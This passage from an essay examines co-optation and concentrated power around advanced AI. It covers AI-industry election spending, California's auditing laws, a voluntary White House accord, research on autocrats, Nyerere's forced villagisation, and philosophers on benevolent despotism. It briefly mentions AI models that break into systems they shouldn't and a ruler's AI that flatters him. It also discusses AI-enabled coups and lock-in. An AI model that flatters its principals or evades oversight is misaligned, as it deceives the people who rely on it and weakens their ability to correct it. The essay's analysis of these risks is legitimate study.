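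Wide access to the best systems would narrow the gap between the public and the powerful. It would help a newspaper investigate the harbour fund, although it wouldn't give the dockworkers back their power to strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. It also argues that some measures are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. Agreements to share power are one example, since a company or country that already knows it has won has little reason to sign one.

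## Are AI companies and governments already doing this?

AI companies and their executives already fund election campaigns, hire former ministers and offer governments cheap software. Most of this is public and legal, and much of it has an ordinary explanation, such as lobbying, a need for expertise or a shared interest in safety. It amounts to co-optation only if the recipients can no longer oppose the companies without suffering consequences they couldn't bear. The record up to December 2026 contains plenty of evidence of influence, especially in the United States, but many of the people the companies tried to influence kept opposing them.

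### Rival election funds

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026 with money from the AI industry. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First backs candidates who want stricter oversight, and half of its donations came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). In the table below, the amounts raised also come from Scripps News, and the spending and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

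| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates who were running in safe seats and often had little record on AI.

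Leading the Future's most direct attack was on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator behind the state's AI law, who ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June and blamed AI "oligarchs", although Public First had spent almost twice as much to help him. Elsewhere the industry's opponents did well. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who designed major AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that several Democrats won after campaigning against data centres. Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

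A politician who wins with a committee's help keeps her seat until the next election, whatever she does about AI. The committee may advertise against her then, but she can look to the other network for support. Most members of Congress can tolerate that risk. Many of them also agreed with their backers beforehand, so the help they received need not have changed their views.

Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, in his June primary. It praised his leadership on AI and on the industry's growth, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). That same month, he and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law that would make large developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give the auditor access to their unredacted records. He may not be defying his backers, since they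 want one national framework instead of many state ones. But his draft would regulate the industry much more tightly than federal law does now.

The spending may also have effects that leave no record. A state legislator who saw $8 million go into one primary might drop her own AI bill, and nobody would know why. A campaign fund can influence people it spends nothing on, just as the greedy ruler kept the farmers and fishermen apart without paying either of them. California's legislature did pass two AI bills in the months after Bores lost. That is some evidence that the spending didn't scare legislators in general, but not strong evidence, because by then the main bill no longer required much of anyone.

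Neither network represents voters who want less AI, since both promote the technology and get most of their money from the tech industry. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, put more than $445 million into the election, almost four times as much as the two networks combined.

### Jobs, software and grants

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until 2024, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI that December to lead its work with national governments. Both men can resign and criticise their employers, and neither is a minister who could block anything. Companies also have a good reason to hire people who know how governments make decisions. The greater danger is that ministers still in office will treat a company leniently because it might employ them later.

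In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. New suppliers often cut prices to win customers, and an agency can switch while two similar products cost the same. Switching becomes harder if its staff build their work around one system before the price rises.

AI companies also fund schools and universities. Google committed $1 billion to education and job training in the United States, according to the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025). Schools mostly have no power over AI companies, so Google had little opposition there to win over with money. In March 2025, OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and software access to a group of fifteen research institutions. A tenured professor can accept such a grant and still publish a paper that damages the company, but a junior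 researcher whose whole project runs on donated computing has more to lose by doing so.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 produced the largest promise so far to share AI wealth. It left the company's non-profit foundation with a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against AI risks. The beneficiaries have no legal right to this money, unlike the workers who drew Bismarck's sick pay, but nobody has to give up a vote or a strike fund to benefit from it.

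### California's auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on who may check AI systems. The final version of SB 813 has little in common with the first.

| Version of SB 813 | Main provision |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity from injury and property claims for AI systems approved by a private certifier |
| May 2025 | A presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which claimants could rebut |
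| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission to write standards for audits |
| September 2026, as signed | State approval of expert auditors, with no commission and no duty to have an audit |

The first version of the bill would have given AI companies the strongest protection, immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of groups, including itself, were qualified. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. Even though the bill would have protected companies, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed it. The next version replaced immunity with the weaker presumption, according to the California Senate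 Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

By the summer of 2026, the legal protection was gone and the argument was about the commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) sets out the objections. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade group, expected state standards to conflict with one another. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill's aims, wanted the legislature to choose some of the members so that the governor would not control the commission.

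Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards and made it explicit that no company has to undergo an audit to operate in California. The next day the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed these changes in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) but still opposed the bill. It feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits in case someone sued them.

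That fear comes from a clause in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is relevant but does not settle the case. The law also lets companies pay the approved auditors who assess them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not use staff who, in the previous twelve months, were responsible at the client for what is being audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes these rules as rigorous.

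OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It therefore publicly disagreed with its own trade association. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that the most powerful models should have to be tested by outsiders and that the government should be able to block their release.

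It is unclear whether this was capture. Trade groups objected to the commission in July, and it was gone from the bill by the end of August. But business groups had opposed the bill from the start, even when it offered immunity, and it passed its last Senate vote by 37 to 0 over their objections. The companies also lost the immunity, which was probably more valuable to them than the removal of the commission. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that makes frontier developers with revenue above $500 million pay for an independent audit every year, so neither was simply trying to avoid audits. Legislators could also reasonably want to know who the auditors were before requiring anyone to hire them, since trade groups had described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent".

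The auditors' potential dependence on a few clients is more worrying. If an auditor with fifty clients loses one over a damaging report, it loses about 2 per cent of its income. An auditor that specialises in the most advanced models might have only five possible clients, so losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. The island's audit office was in much the same position each spring, when its grant came up for renewal. California can withdraw its approval from an auditor with a conflict of interest, which gives the auditor a reason to resist pressure but doesn't replace the lost fee.

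In June, Anthropic published a proposal for evaluators to be funded by governments or from pooled money, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. A company that wanted auditors it could control would have little reason to suggest this. But Anthropic gives up nothing unless someone adopts the proposal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into computer systems, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor would assess the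 same controls. An independent committee of the company's board would receive all the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes.

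On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

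The dates make the accord easier to check, since journalists can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out what the auditors conclude, because none of the four commitments requires companies to publish the findings. The companies also choose their auditors and could dismiss a critical one without breaking any law, so an auditor working under the accord alone is less secure than one also protected by California's rules on payment and conflicts of interest.

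The accord is weak evidence that the industry won over its regulator with promises, because Trump already opposed heavy regulation, which he thinks would hold American companies back in their race with China. A president who wants light rules doesn't need much persuading to accept voluntary ones, and outsiders can't tell his agreement from the result of successful lobbying. The government also gave up none of its powers by signing. Congress can still legislate, and agencies can still investigate.

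The test for co-optation misses a different weakness in the accord. The White House and the six companies can each still oppose the other, but nobody else took part in making the agreement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

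### Pressure on the companies

Governments have also put pressure on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating several of them for unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force with which the companies discuss their voluntary promises. An executive in this position would think carefully before turning down an invitation to the White House, though this doesn't show that any company signed under threat.

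Nine days after signing his laws, Newsom went further and ordered officials to bring the main deadlines forward into 2027. He also told them to advise him by 16 November on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas.

Technology billionaires have spent vast sums courting Trump's favour, according to NDTV Profit. People may pay someone who can hurt them because they are weak, as Cosimo de' Medici did when he paid the head of the Signoria from prison. They may also pay to gain power, so the size of the companies' political spending doesn't show which reason is behind it.

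Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat", keeping out smaller competitors who can't afford to comply. This is a fair worry about some of the rules that large companies support, but it doesn't fit the Illinois bill well, because the bill's $500 million threshold exempts small developers from the audits.

### Who sets the agenda?

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies might capture regulation in the United States. They worried mostly about missing or weak rules, and about rules that overemphasise some goals. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the capture of academic research. Interviews can show what well-informed people suspect, but they can't measure how much any of these channels changed a law. The study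 also predates the election funds, the California laws and the accord.

Agenda-setting is the hardest of these to find in the public record because, as Lukes explained in his account of power's second dimension, a question that nobody raises leaves no votes or amendments to examine. By late 2026 the companies, California and the White House had all settled on audits as the main answer to AI's dangers. The accord's audits cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they shouldn't. The task force's first study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

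These dangers are serious, and a year of AI-enabled hacking is enough to explain much of the emphasis on them, even without lobbying. But neither the accord nor SB 813 requires auditors to examine election spending by a company's owners. An auditor could find every one of these controls working perfectly at a company whose owners had just spent $100 million on an election.

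## Do well-meaning rulers use great power well?

A country's economic growth is hard to attribute to its ruler. Admirers of unchecked rule often cite leaders such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, whose countries grew rich under them, but a country may grow for reasons unrelated to its ruler, and rulers often lose office because the economy has already failed. No dataset records which rulers were sincere, either. Economists have therefore asked how much individual rulers affect growth, and whether the effect is usually good.

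### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office to separate leaders' effects from those of the economy around them. They used deaths from natural causes or accidents because these can come at any time, whereas coups often follow a bad year. Among the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 usable cases. They excluded assassinations, which may have political causes. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after.

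The variance of shifts in growth was 31 per cent higher around these deaths than at other times, which would not be expected if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken estimate from this excess that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, enough to make a country more than 20 per cent richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies.

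China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. But across all 57 deaths in the study, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, so the study shows that autocrats affect growth but not that they tend to raise it. Their effects were strongest where they had no party or legislature to contend with. If that pattern is causal, a governor who absorbs every institution on her island makes the islanders' prosperity depend more on her own ability, which benefits them only if she is highly capable.

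Jones and Olken also looked for evidence of Lord Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. If rulers got worse over time, growth should have improved most after the deaths of those who had served longest, but length of service didn't predict the change in growth. With so few deaths, only a strong pattern would have shown up, and economic growth is a poor measure of a ruler's character.

### Counting the successes

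Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined whether autocrats raise or lower economic growth, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They compared growth during each autocrat's time in office with the average for all countries and years, and counted the autocrats whose growth was significantly higher or lower in statistical terms. If growth under autocrats varied only by chance, about 2.5 per cent of them would have significantly higher growth and about 2.5 per cent significantly lower.

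| Autocrats | Number | Growth clearly above average | Growth clearly below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by luck | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 661 | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| In office more than ten years | 189 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Strictest autocracies only | 277 | 4.7% | 5.8% |

Of the 661 autocrats, about 22 had clearly good records, compared with the 16 or 17 expected from luck alone, and about 45 had clearly bad ones. These counts include rulers of partly democratic countries. In the strictest autocracies, good records were nearly as common as bad ones, which weakens the contrast, but luck could plausibly have produced the 4.7 per cent of rulers there who had good records.

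Even the successful autocrats may not deserve the credit. Their countries grew no faster in the five or ten years after they took power than before, so they seem to have inherited their booms. Growth fell significantly after the unsuccessful autocrats took power, so what they inherited doesn't explain their poor results in the same way.

Rizio and Skali's count of successful autocrats is an upper limit on the number of benevolent autocrats who succeeded, since a selfish ruler may also promote growth. They treat it as a limit on all benevolent autocrats, but a benevolent ruler with a bad plan would be among the failures.

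A model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu may explain why some autocracies do well. In it, a ruler governs well when the elites around him are secure enough to replace him if he doesn't. He performs because he could lose his job, and that threat disappears once he has co-opted everyone able to remove him.

### Selection and chance

The economist William Easterly thinks that most stories about benevolent autocrats come from looking at the winners. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) starts from the finding that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Suppose there are a hundred of each, and ten autocracies boom and ten collapse, while two democracies boom and two collapse. Autocracies then account for ten of the twelve booms, but someone choosing a system of government needs to know how likely an autocracy is to boom. That chance is one in ten, the same as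 its chance of collapse. NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* also questions the basis for calling the first ten autocrats benevolent and the other ten malevolent, when only their results distinguish them.

Easterly found that economic growth varied far more within rulers' terms than between them, and that fast growth usually faded while the same person was in charge. If good rulers caused booms, growth should be fairly steady under one ruler and change when another takes over. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Pennings borrowed methods that researchers use to assess schoolteachers, who may get good results because they have good pupils. They concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about the leader's contribution.

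These economists disagree with one another. Easterly calls the study of leaders' deaths the most rigorous evidence for the other side, but considers its effects too small and short-lived to explain the famous booms. Rizio and Skali think autocrats matter a good deal, mostly for the worse. An exceptional ruler may still have caused a boom, but it means that people choosing a ruler have little chance of recognising such a person in advance, and even afterwards could easily mistake a lucky ruler for a good one.

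### Nyerere's villages

Julius Nyerere led Tanzania almost continuously from independence in 1961 until 1985. He lived modestly, gave up power voluntarily, and had a reputation for sincerity even among his critics. Most Tanzanians farmed scattered plots, and he wanted them to live in villages, where the state could give them schools, clinics and clean water, and they would share some of the work. He called this *ujamaa*, a Swahili word for familyhood.

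Nyerere's party, TANU, absorbed most of the organisations that might have opposed him. In 1964 the government replaced the independent trade union federation with a single union whose leader the president appointed. The following year TANU became the only legal party in mainland Tanzania. Voters still had some power, since two TANU candidates could compete for each seat, and they removed several ministers. But the state took over the main English-language newspaper in 1970 and abolished the elected local councils in 1972. It could also detain people without trial.

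In Ruvuma, in southern Tanzania, some villages had already begun farming communally by choice. Nyerere admired them, but they insisted on running their own affairs, and in 1969 the party's central committee disbanded their association. The country lost a working model and people who knew from experience what made such villages work.

Relatively few farmers moved voluntarily. In November 1973 Nyerere declared that living in villages was now an order. Over the next three years the authorities relocated at least five million people, according to the political scientist James Scott in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials sometimes burned houses so that their owners couldn't return. They often chose sites beside roads, without much regard for soil or water, and many farmers ended up a long walk from their fields.

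Food production fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain. The resettlement was only partly responsible, since a drought and the rise in oil prices also contributed to the shortage. The programme did make schools and clinics easier to reach, and by the early 1980s most children attended primary school. But communal farming never took hold, and average incomes were falling well before Nyerere retired.

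The farmers knew which land flooded and which soil wore out. Nyerere's government had trouble learning this because it had absorbed the people who might have passed it on. A district official had targets for moving people, so reporting that a site had no water meant admitting that he was behind. A union leader owed his post to the president. The council where a councillor might once have complained no longer existed, and a newspaper editor now worked for the state. The leadership could get a false picture without any of them lying. Foreign donors, who admired Nyerere, kept sending aid, which made the mistakes easier to afford.

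In a 1984 interview Nyerere named two things he would not do again: abolishing local government and disbanding the farmers' marketing co-operatives. "We were impatient and ignorant," he said. The remark supports the idea that absorbing critics caused part of the damage, though he may have heard some complaints at the time and dismissed them. Elected governments also persist with bad schemes, but they find it harder to resettle five million voters against their will.

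A much worse disaster followed a similar failure of information in China. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests and the state took grain based on the inflated figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and the campaign continued. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. Peng's dismissal was repression rather than co-optation, but officials learn from both to keep bad news to themselves.

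### Does power change people?

Nyerere may simply have been wrong, without power changing his character. But holding power may also make people more selfish. Samuel Bendahan and three co-authors tested this in 2015 with games played for real money. Some players became leaders and decided how much everyone received. They could act for the good of the group or take more for themselves, which reduced the total.

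In the first experiment, which had 478 participants, leaders were more likely to take the selfish option when they had more followers or more freedom to decide. A second experiment with 240 participants followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but they still acted more selfishly when they had more power. Leaders who had both high power and high testosterone took the most.

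The experiment took place in a laboratory with small sums, and leaders didn't have to deal with the same followers afterward. Leaders with more options also had more ways to be selfish, so greater temptation could explain part of the result without any change in character. The researchers measured testosterone but didn't manipulate it, so its link to the result may reflect some other difference between people.

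The wider research on power has a mixed record. In 2010 researchers reported that standing in a powerful pose raised testosterone and risk-taking in an experiment with 42 people. When others repeated it in 2015 with 200 people, the participants felt more powerful but showed neither effect. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, student "guards" mistreated student "prisoners", but archival records later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough, so the experiment is little evidence of what power does by itself.

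Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This is more hopeful than Bendahan's finding about honesty. Neither result is solid enough to predict how a particular president or chief executive would behave after twenty years in charge.

### One ruler with an obedient AI

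Every ruler in this record had rivals, limited resources and advisers with their own interests. Someone who controlled a superintelligent AI, one that could outthink people at almost everything, might have none of these problems. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it disagree about how such a person would behave. They exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising to answer the other, and published when neither wanted to make more changes.

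Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that fear and competition bring out their worst behaviour. A king who might lose his throne and his family's lives has reason to be cruel, but a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have no such reason. The AI would tell him the truth whenever he asked, and he would give up almost nothing by being generous, so even slight goodwill could make everyone well off. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would probably become a better person. In Herd's words, secure power "probably purifies". Herd puts the chance that whoever gained control would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent, and repeatedly says how unsure he is.

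Cousin_it expects people to fare badly under an AI-assisted ruler, because subjects have usually suffered most where the difference in power was greatest. King Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his temperament can't explain the difference. Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, but Native Americans also fared terribly even though the early United States had little need for their labour. People might therefore suffer even if an AI-assisted ruler didn't need to exploit them. A ruler rich enough to spare resources for others might prefer to spend them on new creatures of his own design. A sincere ruler might impose his religion or ideology on everyone. Rulers also like to hear agreement, so an AI-assisted ruler would probably want an AI that flattered him.

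History offers evidence on some of these premises. Nyerere had goodwill towards his people and still forced millions of them to live as he thought best. He didn't need a superintelligent adviser to learn that a village lacked water, because any farmer there could have told him. Better information helps only if the ruler asks for it and acts on it. Leopold had little to fear from the Congolese, yet his rule over them was brutal, so security from one's subjects evidently isn't enough to make a ruler kind to them.

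No historical case tests Herd's central claim, which is about a ruler with no rivals, practically unlimited wealth, an honest and extremely capable adviser, and no natural end to his reign. The leaders in the growth studies and the students dividing small sums in a laboratory were in very different positions. Herd is right that the usual examples don't refute him, but they don't support him either, and he has to extrapolate from how ordinary people behave when they feel safe. One reader of the debate doubted even that, arguing that moral progress often comes from discomfort. The reader imagined giving the same power to a three-year-old who would face no challenge, and would never mature, unless he asked to.

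### Would sole control prevent worse disasters?

Some people who dislike the idea of a single ruler still think it might be the lesser evil. The 80,000 Hours profile of the problem lists three possible benefits. A sole developer of AI would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no competitors. If one country held all the power, great powers could no longer fight one another. If only one actor had access to the most dangerous capabilities, nobody else could use them to make a biological weapon.

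Herd puts most weight on the danger of many people having AI that can improve itself and invent weapons. In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Peaceful owners would then be vulnerable to the most aggressive one. Preventing an attack might require watching everyone all the time, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

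Cousin_it replies that defences would improve as well. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and the police could shoot down an assassin's drone with drones of their own. A reader objects that defenders would have to be able to stop every weapon anyone ever invented. This is a serious objection to giving everyone unrestricted access to the most powerful AI, but a weaker argument for having only one owner, because many other arrangements are possible. 80,000 Hours suggests that regulation, international agreements and technical progress could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed human morality instead of anyone's orders.

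The benefits of sole control also arrive only after somebody has won. Until then, competitors who believe that one actor will end up with everything have a reason to hurry, take risks and sabotage each other. Herd predicted in an earlier essay that the first group to control such AI would probably try to stop everyone else from getting it, even if the attempt was dangerous. A rival who expected this would have a reason to strike before that group was ready. So pursuing sole control could cause the race and the war that its defenders hope to prevent.

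The winner would also be unrepresentative of the public. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes leaders of the leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. Herd shares Hadshar's concern that people of bad character are overrepresented in such positions, though he thinks most powerful people are only modestly worse than average.

Suppose each possible ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, which is within Herd's range. A world divided equally among a hundred rulers would probably have about five horrible ones, who together would rule about 5 per cent of humanity. Their subjects might escape to a neighbouring country, and the neighbours might intervene. With one ruler for the whole world, there is a 5 per cent chance that everybody lives under a horrible one. The average number of victims is the same in both cases,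 but the victims of a world ruler would have no other country to flee to or get help from.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Death puts a dependable limit on an ordinary dictator's rule. Growth in Mozambique averaged minus 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in an air crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4 per cent, according to Jones and Olken. A ruler's death doesn't raise growth on average, because good rulers die too, but it gives a country the chance to abandon a policy that the ruler would never have given up.

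80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values permanently, even after the leader's death. Such a government would not face strikes, and if it ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. This lock-in could do great harm even if the ruler meant well. In its profile, 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Many educated Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, and one of them with an obedient AI might in good faith have built a stable, prosperous world where slavery was widespread.

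Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to bind himself to one set of values, because he would lose the freedom to change his mind. If so, his values might stay open to change while the distribution of power stayed fixed, and only he could correct his mistakes. 80,000 Hours grants that a ruler who cared about ethics might reflect more deeply than a divided world would. He would still draw on a narrow range of experience, and the people his policies hurt would be heard only if he chose to ask them.

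Economic errors can become entrenched in a similar way. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Daron Acemoglu in which a society run by its main business owners can at first grow faster than a democracy. The owners keep newcomers out, which does little harm while they are the most productive people in the economy. Later the best opportunities move to other industries and other people, but the barriers remain, and the society falls behind, even though its original rulers may have been well qualified when they started.

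Tanzania was able to change course. Many farmers gradually returned to their old land once officials stopped forcing them to stay, and Nyerere's successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, abandoned much of his economic programme. The farmers could return because the state couldn't watch every field, and Mwinyi could change policy because Nyerere had retired. A ruler with enough obedient AI could monitor all the farmland and might never have to give up power.

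## Is such rule wrong even if people live well under it?

Suppose the governor makes none of Nyerere's mistakes. She is kind and competent, and the islanders are healthier and richer than they would be under anyone else, but they can't remove or overrule her. Any objection to her rule must then be about how power is distributed or what powerlessness does to people.

Immanuel Kant called kindly paternal rule "the greatest conceivable despotism" in *Theory and Practice* (1793). Alexis de Tocqueville described a mild, protective kind of servitude in the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*. John Stuart Mill attacked the ideal of the good despot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Pettit (2026) defended his long-held view that a person with a kindly master is still unfree in *Domination and Subordination*.

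| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Adults may seek happiness in their own way if they leave others equally free. A paternal ruler decides for them how they should be happy. | Paternal rule is despotic, however kind the ruler is. |
| Tocqueville | A government that manages everyday life leaves people little use for their own will. People who seldom use their will gradually lose it. | Mild rule degrades people without tormenting them. |
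| Mill | People develop their minds and public spirit by acting on questions they can influence. Under a despot, they can't influence public questions. | Even a perfect despot stunts the people she rules. |
| Pettit | A free person doesn't need anyone's permission to make life's basic choices. Someone with unchecked power can withdraw permission at will. | Her subjects are unfree even if she never interferes. |

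Kant and Pettit object to the arrangement itself, so their arguments don't depend on how the islanders turn out. Tocqueville and Mill predict damage to people's characters, and evidence could prove them wrong.

### Deciding what makes people happy

Kant argues that people disagree too much about happiness for any general law to rest on it. Under a paternal government, adults have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they should be happy, and on her kindness in wanting them to be happy at all.

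His objection is narrower than it first seems. He lets a ruler promote prosperity to keep the state strong, so he could accept the governor's clinics, but not forcing farmers into villages for their own good. The governor could also avoid most of his objection by giving every islander an equal income to spend as they liked, even if she still made every public decision alone.

Kant was not a democrat by modern standards. He thought that women, servants and labourers should not vote, and that subjects had no right to resist even a tyrant. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolute monarchs, but as rulers who would begin a transition to self-government.

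Kant did insist on one protection, "freedom of the pen", the right to publish criticism of the ruler's measures. He argued that a ruler who means well would want to correct her mistakes, and that silencing critics keeps her from learning about them. The governor has banned nothing, so she formally respects this right, but hiring the columnist has left her as uninformed as a ban would have.

### Losing the ability to decide

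Tocqueville observed that Roman emperors could kill anyone they liked but had little control over most people's daily lives. He feared a gentler power that would control much more of daily life. It would be like a parent who, instead of preparing children for adulthood, wanted them never to grow up. He worried more about small decisions than great ones, because people obey in small matters every day and get used to giving up their will. He thought voting every few years wouldn't cure this, though an elected guardian was far better than one who answered to nobody.

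Mill first concedes nearly every benefit claimed for a good despot, including wise laws, fair courts and light taxes. He notes that this is a large concession, because the despot would need to know what was happening in every district. Even so, he thinks that few people will study public questions if their conclusions can have no effect, and that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.

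He also considers a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and an elected council. Sooner or later most people will oppose something she wants. She can then give way and become a constitutional monarch, silence them, or live in permanent conflict with them. Co-optation gives the governor another option, because a majority is much less likely to form against her if she has already hired everyone who might lead it.

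Mill thinks that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because comfort weakens people's will to resist. His example is Augustus, whose rule he says prepared the Romans for Tiberius. Tacitus says the Romans submitted because the boldest of them were already dead, which would explain their submission equally well.

South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence against Mill. Both became stable democracies after decades of authoritarian rule, so their people had evidently not lost the ability to govern themselves. Mill might not have been surprised, since he believed that any real education eventually makes people demand control of their own affairs. But both countries had opposition movements that survived repression, so they don't show what would happen under a ruler who had won almost everyone over. It's also unclear how much thinking a vote encourages in a large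 democracy, where one ballot almost never changes the result.

Mill limited his argument to peoples he considered civilised, and he defended the East India Company, which employed him in London, in its rule over India. His exception for other peoples is dangerous because any ruler can claim that her subjects aren't ready to govern themselves. If she makes every decision, she also denies them the practice that would make them ready.

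### The kindly master

So far, domination has meant being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, which is close to Pettit's definition. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where the standard image of unfreedom was a slave with a gentle master. The master's kindness makes him less likely to interfere, but he still has the power to do so.

Pettit's modern example is an employee who can speak out at election time only because her boss, who could fire her for it, is willing to let her. Pettit asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't ask for protection against every slight, and he accepts that public opinion can sometimes restrain the powerful as well as law does. But the villagers in the north have good reason to fear or defer to a governor who could close their clinic.

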